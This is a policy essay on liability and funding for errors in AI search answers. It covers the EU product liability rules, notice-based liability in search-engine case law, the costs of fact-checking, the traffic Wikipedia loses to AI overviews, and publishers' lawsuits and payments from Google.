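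British practice differs somewhat, with some insurers writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling separate cover for malfunctioning AI tools in May 2025, as *From Model Design to Organizational Design* notes.

If a platform's insurance excludes AI errors, the platform has more reason to check its answers, because it has to pay for the harm itself. That holds only if it has the money. If a travel site goes bankrupt after a large claim, the traveller bears the cost. Separate AI insurance avoids that, and it also preserves the reason to check if the insurer charges less for systems that make fewer mistakes.

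### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes some way towards making companies pay. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and holds manufacturers liable for the harm that a defective product causes, even if they weren't at fault. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on the company's own servers, whether or not users pay. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An answer engine available before then stays under the old rules until a substantial modification, such as a major software update, makes it legally a new product.

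Several provisions are close to what supporters of company checking want. A warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if somebody else made it. When a platform builds a developer's defective model into its product, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and a contract between the companies can't limit that right. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court should presume the defect once the claimant shows it is likely. But a court may reduce the compensation if the reader was negligent.

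But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone isn't enough. The directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets, the rejected tenant's lost flat or the damage to Walters's reputation. The two publishers in the Munich case couldn't use it either, if they sued as companies. All of them would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

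Of the examples here, only the wrong drug dose might qualify. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of e-books, from the definition of a product. A patient would argue that the defect was in the software that wrote the answer. The company would reply that information caused the harm, just as if the dose had come from a misprinted e-book. The text doesn't settle which of them is right.

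### Withheld answers, higher prices and smaller rivals

A company that has to pay for its mistakes but earns little from its correct answers may show too few answers. In the SUV experiment, an AI answer saved about 54 cents' worth of time. Suppose an answer like that earns the company 2 cents in advertising, and one in a thousand causes $100 of harm, or 10 cents per answer on average. The answer is worth showing, because readers gain 54 cents for every 10 cents of harm. But a company that pays for all the harm loses an average of 8 cents per answer, so it withholds the answer. A company that pays for none of the harm would show the answer even if the average harm were $5, far more than readers gain.

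Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some uses of AI may stop being profitable and write, "We're OK with this outcome." If an answer engine stopped showing an overview, most readers would lose little, because they would still have the source list and could spend an extra minute or two reading it. The loss would be greater for someone who can't easily understand the sources, such as a patient reading a medical paper.

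Making companies pay only when they were careless would reduce the problem. American judges often explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which Pardolesi and Tassone give as *B* < *PL*. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less (*B*) than the probability of the accident (*P*) times the loss (*L*). In the example above, if no precaution costing less than 10 cents an answer would have prevented the harm, the company isn't negligent and can go on showing the answer. But a court then has to find out which precautions were available and what they would have cost, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Calabresi's rule avoids that inquiry. Judge Cason preferred a negligence standard in the Walters case, and Rivers applied a similar standard of reasonable care to Air Canada.

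Companies would also pass on what they pay, through higher prices, more advertising or fewer free services. Calabresi regarded this as an advantage because, as with insurance, all the customers share a loss that would otherwise fall on one of them. If false overviews cost Google $1 billion a year, that would be 40 cents for each of its 2.5 billion monthly users. Spreading the cost isn't entirely fair, since people who look up film dates would help pay for mistakes in answers about drug doses. But it would also compensate people such as the rejected tenant, who may never have used the service.

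Smaller companies have a stronger complaint, because they have fewer readers over whom to spread the cost of a check. A $30 check costs 0.03 cents per reader for a service with 100,000 readers per statement, but 30 cents per reader for a service with 100. That is less than the 60 cents a reader would spend checking the statement herself, but it may be much more than the service earns from her. Insurance exclusions probably also hurt small companies more, since a large company can more easily pay a claim from its own funds. Strict liability could therefore leave the market to Google and a few others, and competition would put even less pressure on them to keep answers accurate.

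The EU directive makes one concession to small software firms. If a company builds a small firm's software into its product, the two can agree that the company won't try to recover compensation from the firm, although an injured person still can. This helps a small firm that supplies a larger one, but not a small firm that runs its own answer engine.

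## The case for liability after notice, as with search engines

A small answer engine can't pay someone to check every statement before a reader sees it, but it can probably afford to check the few that people complain about. Notice-based liability requires only those checks, because the company is liable for unlawful content only if it learned of the content and then failed to act. The person harmed by a false statement therefore has to find it before the company has to look into it.

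Courts developed this rule for intermediaries, which the German legal scholar Hofmann (2026) describes as services that pass on a violation somebody else has committed. When a search engine's source list led readers to a web page containing a lie about someone, courts had to decide whether the search engine was responsible for finding the lie. American, German, European and Australian courts all decided that it wasn't, at least until someone complained. They disagreed about what should happen after the complaint.

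### The United States: no duty even after a complaint

Before 1996, American defamation law could hold a publisher, such as a newspaper, liable for a libel it had printed unknowingly, but a distributor, such as a bookseller, only for a libel he knew about. A New York court then held Prodigy, an online service, to the publisher's standard because it screened and edited its message boards and advertised that it did. A service that checked its users' posts therefore risked more liability than one that ignored them. Congress reversed this with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which no online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

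That left open whether a service had to act once it knew about a libel. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Kenneth Zeran's complaint, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) message board in April 1995 for T-shirts that made fun of the Oklahoma City bombing, six days after it happened. Buyers were to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he ran his business on that number, so he couldn't change it. He called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more posts appeared over the next four days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

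Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookseller, and that his calls had given it the knowledge that makes a distributor liable. The court held that Section 230 ruled out this kind of liability too. It reasoned that each complaint would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment and an immediate decision. Because a service could be liable only for leaving posts up, it would take down whatever anyone complained about. Complaining would be free, so anyone who disliked a post could use a complaint to threaten the service. Services would also avoid searching their own boards for libels, because they would be liable for any they found and left up.

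FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court was wrong and that its opinion was less carefully considered than the trial judge's, which had reached the same result. But courts applied the ruling widely, including to search engines.

Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found an extract with the words "indecency with a child" followed by the name of one of his lawsuits. The extract came from a page of Texas case summaries, where his unrelated case came right after one about child abuse. Anyone who opened the page would have seen that the cases were separate, but the extract showed only an ellipsis between them. O'Kroley, representing himself, sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion.

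O'Kroley lost, although Google had kept the extract up after he complained. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit treated Google's changes to spacing and fonts as ordinary editing, which Section 230 protects. The ellipsis came from the original page, so Google hadn't materially contributed to whatever was unlawful about the text. An AI model that merged the two cases into one sentence would have made the false connection itself. The judges also noted that the top results for O'Kroley's name were now all about his lawsuit, so hardly anyone would see the old extract.

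Goldman, in *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?*, concluded from the trial court's ruling in the same case that Section 230 protects search extracts based on other people's content, "however prepared". The protection applies only if the service doesn't itself "create or develop" the material, a limit Popyer (2016) discussed in *Cache-22* in connection with Google's search suggestions.

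A person in O'Kroley's position can document and prove the error, and the search engine still doesn't have to do anything. He can sue whoever wrote the original text, if he can find them. Zeran never sued the person who wrote the posts, whom nobody had identified.

### Germany: a duty that starts with knowledge

German law protects people's reputations through a general right of personality, and companies have a similar right. In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, applied this law to search suggestions. In May 2010, the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, identified in the judgment as R.S., typed his name into Google. Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either, and that no search result showed one.

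The Cologne appeals court had ruled against R.S. because it took the suggestions to mean only that other people had typed those words or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, so these suggestions amounted to a statement that R.S. had some factual connection with Scientology or fraud. Google's program, not a third party, had made that connection, so the suggestions were Google's "own" content and the statutory protection for passing on other people's content didn't apply.

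But the BGH didn't make Google liable for every false suggestion. Google had done nothing wrong by building the software, so the only possible complaint was that it had failed to take precautions. The judges thought that checking all suggestions in advance would make the service impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A filter might work for child pornography, for example, but none could catch every violation of personality rights. They held that Google's duty to check begins when it learns of a violation, and that it must then prevent violations of that kind in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had met this duty.

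Five years later, the BGH decided a case about ordinary search results and set a higher threshold. A couple wanted Google to stop linking to pages that insulted them and to filter out new ones. Google had already removed several links at their request. According to BGH (2018), the linked pages were other people's content, and indexing them didn't make them Google's own. Google had to act only after a specific notice made it aware of an obvious violation, one clearly recognisable at first sight. The court's examples included calls for violence, obvious cases of mistaken identity and pages whose author had already lost a final court judgment. The insults to the couple were harsh, but they related to the couple's alleged role in an internet forum, so the violation wasn't obvious and the couple lost.

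Google had a duty to act on a false suggestion as soon as it learned that the suggestion was unlawful, but it had a duty to act on a link only if a reader of the complaint could see at once that the linked page was unlawful.

### The European Union: what the complainant must prove

EU data protection law offers individuals another route. In *Google Spain v AEPD* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person's privacy generally outweighs both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding a page by searching for that person's name. The balance can shift if, for example, the person plays a role in public life. The court's press release, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014), explains that people can apply directly to the search engine to have a result removed, and can go to the authorities if it refuses.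 They don't have to ask the website's publisher first.

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union hadn't settled who has to find out whether a page is true. Two managers of an investment group later asked Google to remove articles from the results for their names, saying the articles made false claims about the group. Google replied that it didn't know whether the claims were false. In *TU and RE v Google*, the court divided the work of finding out between the managers and Google, as it explained in *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022).

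The complainant has to show that the information, or a part of it that isn't minor, is manifestly inaccurate. He needs to bring only the evidence he could reasonably be expected to find, and he doesn't need a court judgment against the publisher. The search engine has to weigh what he sends and remove the link if the evidence is sufficient, but it doesn't have to look for facts he hasn't supplied. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious from his evidence, the search engine can refuse, and he can then go to the data protection authority or a court, which has to carry out the checks. While the case is pending, a search engine that knows about it has to warn users that someone disputes the page's accuracy.

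Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the court before it ruled, would have required the search engine to carry out whatever checks were within its specific capacities (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-460/20*, 2022). The judges instead left most of that work to the complainant and, in doubtful cases, to the state. Companies can't use this route, because data protection law covers only individuals.

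### Australia: a link is not publication

George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, represented clients well known from the city's "gangland wars". In 2004, the press widely reported that police had charged him and one client with conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him a year later. In 2016 he found that a Google search for his name returned a 2004 newspaper article about him. He asked Google to remove the result, but it didn't.

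The trial judge held that Google had published the article, comparing it to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over with a bookmark at the right page. But she held Google liable only from a reasonable time after Defteros notified it, a period the appeals court accepted was seven days. She awarded him $40,000.

The High Court of Australia's *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022) set the award aside. Most of the judges found that a link only makes an article easier to reach and doesn't help communicate its content, so Google hadn't published the article and wasn't liable for libel, even after the complaint. UTS (2022), a commentary from a Sydney university, stresses how limited the majority's conclusions were and how much the five judgments differed. Sookman (2022) points out that a search engine might still be liable if a result entices people to click or endorses the linked page's content.

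### Why courts didn't make search engines check first

The most practical reason for imposing liability only after notice was the volume of material. The trial judge in the Defteros case found that Google handled more than 100 billion searches a month, at least 15% of them never made before, and that its software couldn't tell whether a web page was true, false or defamatory. When the BGH announced its 2018 ruling, the presiding judge, Gregor Galke, said that having to check every link would paralyse the service, according to *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018).

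The BGH also reasoned that individuals can't make sensible use of the web without search engines, so it refused to impose any duty that would endanger these services or make them disproportionately hard to run. The Munich court quotes this passage in LG München I (2026), its judgment on Google's AI overviews.

A search engine also usually has no relationship with the people who write the pages it links to. A company that hosts a blog can ask the blogger whether an accusation is true. Google can't easily ask the writer of a linked page, so it often has only the complainant's version. The BGH feared that a search engine in this position would remove anything doubtful to avoid trouble, making lawful articles practically impossible to find. Removing a link also hides the whole article, even if only one sentence in it is false.

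The same danger worried the American judges in Zeran's case, who removed the duty altogether. The German court kept the duty but raised the standard a complaint has to meet, so that a search engine can safely ignore doubtful complaints.

### Carrying the rule over to AI answers

The best argument for applying notice-based liability to AI answers comes from the autocomplete case. The BGH decided that the suggestions were Google's own content but did not require Google to check them in advance. Someone who favours the notice rule can therefore accept that an AI overview is Google's own statement, written by its model, and still argue that Google should have to check it only after a complaint.

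The arithmetic can favour this too. Suppose an answer engine writes a million answers about private individuals and small firms, and one in a thousand contains a false statement that costs the person or firm $5,000. The total harm is $5 million. At the earlier price of $30 a check, examining all the answers would cost $30 million. Now suppose the company checks only when someone complains. One victim in ten does, and for every justified complaint there are nine unjustified ones, so the company makes 1,000 checks. If a justified complaint arrives in time to prevent half the harm, the results look like this:

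| | No duty to check | Check after a complaint | Check everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's cost of checking | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000,000 |
| Harm to the people described | $5,000,000 | $4,750,000 | $0 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $4,780,000 | $30,000,000 |

Liability after notice has the lowest total cost, because each $30 check goes to an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being false instead of one in a thousand. But the people the answers describe bear more than 99% of that cost. Checking every answer would be the cheapest of the three if it cost less than $4.78 an answer and caught every false one.

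The complainant also knows things that the company doesn't. Mark Walters could have told OpenAI in a minute that he had never been treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation, while an OpenAI employee would have had to research it. Under a notice rule, a small answer engine would probably get few complaints, so its costs would grow with its size. This answers the worry that strict liability would leave the market to Google.

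Grünecker, a German law firm, argues in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that an answer engine writes its answers on the spot from outside sources, and that making it liable for each one as its own statement could lead it to restrict too much. The firm favours "managed responsibility", under which companies must investigate substantiated complaints and correct any errors they find.

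Overblocking is actually less of a problem with AI answers than with links. If Google deletes a sentence from an overview, nobody's article disappears. So a notice rule for AI answers could be stricter than the one for links. The company might have to act on any well-founded complaint, as with search suggestions, and not only on obvious ones. The Munich court, which refused to give Google the protection that search engines have, nevertheless thought that a duty to check that starts with a complaint might be worth considering, as long as it wasn't limited to obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anybody. (A Berlin court, ruling days later on trademark and competition claims, saw AI answers more as Google does, as summaries of other people's pages.)

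But the same facts weaken the case for waiting for a complaint. If Google can make the comparison without outside help afterward, it can also make it beforehand, at least for some answers. The BGH excused search engines partly because they couldn't do this.

### What it takes to complain

A notice rule helps only people who know they have something to complain about. R.S., O'Kroley and Defteros all discovered the problem by searching for their own names. Searching works for links, because it usually gives much the same list the next day. It works less well for AI answers, which can change from one day to the next, as ChatGPT's did about Walters.

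Someone who finds a false answer has to record it before it changes. The two publishers in the Munich case had to show the court that the overviews had appeared, and they relied on copies attached to emails and a printout of a results page.

Complaining was also slow, even for publishers with lawyers, which a lone fiddler or tenant may not have. The publishers first saw the false overview on 20 January 2026, and their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, so they sent the complaint again. On 10 February a search still produced an overview with similar main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and the new one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar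 kind. The judgment came on 28 May.

Proof is also a problem, because it's usually harder to show that something never happened than that it did. A tenant can get a certificate that he has no criminal record, but not one that he has never run a scam. In the Munich case, Google argued that it couldn't know whether the publishers had any connection with the dubious firms in the overview, and that the complaint therefore didn't reveal an obvious violation. It also pointed to real complaints from the publishers' customers about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. *TU and RE* would ease this burden for an individual, who has to supply only the evidence he can reasonably be expected to find. But if Google can still refuse whenever that evidence leaves room for doubt, he still needs a regulator or a judge.

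A person falsely accused on a linked page can also sue the page's author. The American judges relied on this when they protected AOL, stressing that whoever wrote the posts remained responsible for them. If an AI model has made up the accusation, there is no other author to sue. The Munich court saw a gap in the law's protection here, since a victim whose complaint was not obviously valid would have no claim against anyone.

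Supporters of the notice rule can answer some of these objections by changing its details. The rule could require the company to keep a record of its answers, so that victims don't need screenshots, and to respond within a fixed time, like the seven days in the Defteros case. It could also include the duty from the autocomplete ruling to prevent similar violations in future. That duty matters more for AI answers than for links, because an AI model can repeat a false accusation in different words, and the victim would otherwise have to complain about each version. Google could meet it fairly easily by showing no overview when someone searches for the victim's name together with the word "scam".

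The point from Zeran's case about services that search for their own mistakes is harder to answer. If liability begins with knowledge, a company has little reason to audit its AI answers, because it will be liable for any errors it finds and doesn't fix, while a less careful competitor that never finds them won't be. Counting only outside complaints would still give the company little reason to audit, and would let it leave up a false accusation it had found until the victim complained.

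All of these cases were also about people whom a web page or a suggestion described, not readers who believed something false and acted on it. The managers, the lawyer and the fraud suspect could each find the statement and complain while it was still doing damage. A patient who takes a wrong dose from an AI answer finds out only afterwards, so a complaint can help only later patients.

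## The case for funding publishers and fact-checkers in common

Checking an AI answer requires a reliable source to compare it with. A patient can compare the dose with the package leaflet, and Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites. Someone first had to establish the facts and write them down. Supporters of a common fund argue that answer engines depend on reporting, reference works and fact-checks that other people pay for, and that everyone who benefits should share the cost.

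Suppose a local newspaper spends $400 of a reporter's time finding out that the town's tap water is safe again after a leak. Twenty thousand residents would each pay 10 cents to know, so the answer is worth $2,000 to the town. But no resident would pay $400 alone, and the newspaper can't easily collect 10 cents from each. Copyright protects the wording of its article but not the fact that the water is safe, and subscribers can tell their neighbors.

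Source lists partly solved this problem for the newspaper, because people who wanted the fact had to visit the page, where they saw advertisements. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a range of about $9 to $31 in advertising revenue per thousand page views. At those rates, 20,000 visits bring in $180 to $616, so the article might cover its cost. If an overview now gives residents the answer directly and keeps 40% of them from visiting, about the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured in their experiment, the newspaper earns $108 to $370 and loses money even at the top rate.

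Google could make up the difference, but Perplexity and OpenAI would then get the same fact for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and it's hard to keep out people who don't pay. Street lighting is a standard example, and towns usually pay for it out of taxes. A common fund would pay for checked facts in a similar way, with money from answer-engine companies, taxpayers or both.

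### What a fact-check costs

Fact-checkers are journalists who investigate claims already in circulation and publish a verdict with their evidence. They come closest to producing checked facts as a product, so their financial accounts give some idea of what verification costs.

A fact-check costs roughly $600 and takes one person about three and a half days, according to an estimate based on two sources. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected all 117,993 English-language reports that 39 organisations following the profession's codes of practice published between 1995 and 2025. In their busiest year, these organisations published more than 20,000 reports, or about 500 each. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. The median organisation had a budget between $100,000 and $500,000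 and six to ten full-time staff. The estimate assumes an organisation with a budget of $300,000 and eight staff that publishes 500 reports a year.

The true figure could easily be half or twice that. The estimate may be too low because English-language organisations in their busiest year probably publish more than most. It may also be too high, since the budgets pay for videos and for the media literacy programmes that two-thirds of the organisations run.

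A reader can check a claim much faster, though less thoroughly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used prototype checking tools on articles containing data. They took 24 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each, and couldn't settle 11% of the claims. At the earlier rate of 30 cents a minute, each check costs $1.20. A $600 fact-check is therefore worth its cost once it saves about 500 readers from checking the claim themselves, even without counting readers who would otherwise have believed something false.

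But the 500 readers won't pay for it. In the survey, 96.4% of organisations put no fact-checks behind a paywall, since a correction that only subscribers can read does little to stop a rumour. Yacine Le Forestier, an editor at the news agency AFP, told Nieman Lab that fact-checkers had not yet convinced the public that their work was worth paying for.

### Who pays fact-checkers now

There are few fact-checkers, and their number is falling. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, found 437 active projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author took a buyout. Even PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers, has only about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, according to iMEdD Lab.

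Much of the money for fact-checking came from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and paid fact-checkers to help identify and flag hoaxes on its platforms. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, were in the programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). On 7 January that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States. It continued elsewhere through 2025.

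Meta's share of the average fact-checking organisation's revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. The share from TikTok, which also funds fact-checkers, fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Grants are now the largest source of revenue, at 46.2%, but the US government has closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had supported media in poorer countries. More than half of the organisations relied on a single source for at least 50% of their revenue. Over a third cut staff during the year, and only 22.6% called their finances sustainable. Logically Facts, an Irish fact-checker, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

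The companies that run answer engines have hardly begun to fill the gap. In 2025, only 2.9% of the organisations, about four, had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 5% a year earlier. AI companies' software was allowed to copy the websites of 62.8%, while 14.6% blocked it and the rest weren't sure. Some of those that allowed it may want the widest possible audience for their corrections, whether or not they are paid.

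### Volunteers instead of professionals

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system like Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes correcting or adding to a post, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to attach its opinions to the other side's posts, and Meta doesn't have to pay anyone to write the notes.

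The same rule makes notes slow to appear, because agreement has to build up first, and on the most divisive claims it may never do so. The notes also partly depend on professional fact-checking. Volunteers often cite fact-checkers, particularly when a post repeats part of a wider rumour, and they can link to a three-day investigation only if somebody has paid for it.

Community Notes would also be hard to apply to AI answers. A note works because everyone who sees the post sees the same words, and hundreds of people may be around to rate the note. An AI answer may have only one reader, with nobody else to rate a note she writes. Volunteers could still correct the pages the answers draw on, roughly as Wikipedia editors already do.

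### What overviews cost Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia to measure how many visits AI Overviews take from a source. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes monthly figures for how many visits each article gets from search engines. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. So for most of 2024, many readers of English Wikipedia saw overviews, while most readers of German Wikipedia didn't.

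The researchers took 499,927 articles that exist in both languages and compared visits before and after May.

| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The German articles also lost visits, so overviews can't explain all of the English decline. If the English articles had followed the German ones, they would have kept 89.2% of their visits, but they kept only 84.3%, which is about 5.5% fewer visits than expected (84.3/89.2 ≈ 0.945). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's statistical model gives 5.45%, and a comparison with 530,873 French articles gives 4.82%. Xu and colleagues attribute a figure of about 15% to the same study, but that figure predates the October 2026 version.

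The method assumes that without overviews, English and German traffic would have kept moving in proportion. To test this, the researchers reran the analysis as if overviews had arrived in March 2024 and found no significant drop. They also calculated that the result holds if the two languages later drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40% of the biggest drift before May, which isn't a wide margin. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in 2024, for example, some of the 5% is due to ChatGPT.

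Other limits probably make the estimate too low for readers who saw overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google showed overviews for only some searches, and the figures include traffic from other search engines. If American readers accounted for the whole drop, their visits fell by about 13%. Overviews have also become much more common since 2024.

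Even a 5% fall means about 100 million fewer visits a month. The researchers estimate that a website with advertising would lose $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. Wikipedia has no advertising, but it needs readers because volunteers write and correct it. Earlier research suggests that people contribute more to articles with larger audiences, and people can't fix mistakes in articles they never open. If fewer visitors mean fewer corrections, overviews could make Wikipedia, which they often cite, less reliable. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't measure this, and they cite another study that found more comments on Reddit, a discussion site, after overviews began to send people there.

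### Pages that live on advertising

Many of the other pages that overviews cite earn their money from visits. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the cited pages in their sample, while Google still showed its own sponsored links beside the overviews and sometimes above them. The pages with advertising could lose money, but the count doesn't measure how much they lost, because a reader who gets an answer from an overview might never have opened the cited page.

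The music site Stereogum blames AI overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These are the worst cases, so they aren't a guide to what a typical site has lost, and the explanations are the publishers' own. In a survey of large publishers, the median publisher had 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

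Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025) replied in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that the company's products send "billions of clicks per day" to other websites, which can be true even if the number is falling.

### Repairs that nobody pays for

Some of the cost falls on people who neither wrote the answer nor asked for it. Chatbots sometimes invent references, and readers then ask librarians to find them. A librarian can usually find a real article within a couple of minutes, but with an invented one she may check the journal's index, try another spelling of the author's name and ask a colleague at a bigger library before she is sure it doesn't exist. If each of these searches takes 40 minutes at $60 an hour, a thousand invented references cost libraries $40,000, and the company whose model invented them pays none of it.

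Librarians don't charge students for checking sources that a chatbot cited, and unlike the New York lawyers who uncovered false citations, they have no judge who can order anyone to repay them. A common fund could support libraries in general, but paying for this work by the hour would be difficult because few libraries have a reason to record which searches began with a chatbot.

### Publishers in court

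Publishers have tried to get compensation through competition law. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, sued Google in 2025. They said that to appear in search results, they had to let Google use their work in AI overviews, which then took their visitors. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the old arrangement, content for traffic, as a "fundamental fair exchange".

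On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, dismissed both suits. The publishers had accused Google of reciprocal dealing, meaning that it did business with them only if they did business with it. Mehta found that they had described an expectation that Google would send them visitors if they made their work available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026).

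*グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese trade report, explains why the other claims failed too. The publishers had also accused Google of tying, or making customers take one product to get another, but they hadn't shown that search and overviews were separate products. Their claim that Google was trying to monopolise a market failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. In March, Mehta had already dismissed a similar suit by the owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi (Law360, *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*, 2026).

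Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but he thought Congress or regulators were better placed to deal with it. That supports the case for a common fund, since courts applying existing competition rules seem unlikely to create one. The dismissals don't settle whether overviews infringe copyright, which can depend partly on whether a copy replaces the original in the market.

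### Opting out

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI answers. In response, Google added a switch to Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. According to Insites, a site that uses the switch disappears from AI Overviews and AI Mode but keeps its ordinary ranking. Google gave the switch to some British sites first and says it will offer it worldwide after the test. Many British publishers have already blocked Google from using their work in AI answers, according to MediaCat's *Study*.

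A publisher can lose visits if it is the only one to opt out of Google's AI overviews. Suppose ten newspapers report on a council's budget. Without an overview, each gets 100 visits from Google. With one, each gets 60 from the ordinary results and 5 from the links in the overview. If one newspaper opts out, Google can write the overview from the other nine, and the newspaper that left drops from 65 visits to 60. If all ten opt out and no overview appears, each goes back to 100. They would all gain by leaving together, but an agreement to do so might itself break competition law.

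Agarwal and Sen make the same general point, that the overview keeps readers away from a publisher whether or not the publisher appears in it. They also worry that opting out will hurt publishers more over time if appearing in overviews starts to affect ordinary rankings.

Opting out could also make AI answers worse. A newspaper that pays reporters has more to protect, and so more reason to leave, than a site that copies other people's articles. If enough careful publishers leave, Google will write its answers from weaker pages and have less to check them against. Under the British rules, a publisher can withhold its work but can't make Google pay for it. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for website owners, complained that the rules don't "provide a mechanism for monetisation".

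### Google's payments

Google has begun to pay some publishers through an "AI contribution pilot". They get money when their content "significantly" contributes to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) reports that one earned more than $1 million in a year and another $50,000 to $60,000.

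The publisher sees a monthly sum on its dashboard but not how Google arrived at it. Google decides what counts as a significant contribution, and it can end the pilot as Meta ended its programme. Davies and Guaglione quote critics who see the pilot mainly as protection against lawsuits. It has attracted small and medium-sized publishers more than large ones. In that respect it is better than private licences, which only the biggest newspapers have the power to negotiate.

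The bigger weakness for fact-checking is that Google pays pages for contributing to an answer, whether or not they are right. A fact-check does the most good when it stops Google's system from repeating a false claim at all, but it may then earn nothing, because none of its text appears in an answer.

### What a fund would cost, and who would run it

Supporting the world's fact-checkers would be cheap by the standards of the companies involved. Their average budget is about $360,000, using the middle of each budget band in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey and counting organisations in the top band at only $1 million. Funding all 437 projects at that level would cost roughly $160 million a year, or about 6 cents for each monthly user of AI Overviews. Funding reporting in general would cost far more, and it would be hard to tell which reporting answer engines depend on.

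A small common fund already exists. The International Fact-Checking Network's Global Fact Check Fund gave $30,000 each to 25 of the 51 eligible organisations in one round, according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*. At $600 per fact-check, each grant pays for about 50. The grants keep organisations going, but they depend on donors who can stop giving.

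A levy set by law would be more reliable than Meta's voluntary funding, because one chief executive couldn't cancel it. But it would also give governments leverage over the people who check what politicians say. Nearly three in ten organisations in the survey had faced pressure, restrictions or interference from the authorities in 2025. The fund would therefore need a board that neither the companies nor a minister could dismiss, and selection rules that don't depend on fact-checkers' verdicts.

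### Would the money get answers checked?

A newspaper can spend a payment from the fund on reporters, but it has no reason to check AI answers, and people who read an overview are no better protected until Google uses what the reporters find. The overview that wrongly described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon cited pages that were correct. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully it reported them. Better-funded sources would reduce errors in the cited pages, such as a wrong date or an old rumour, but not those that Google's model adds.

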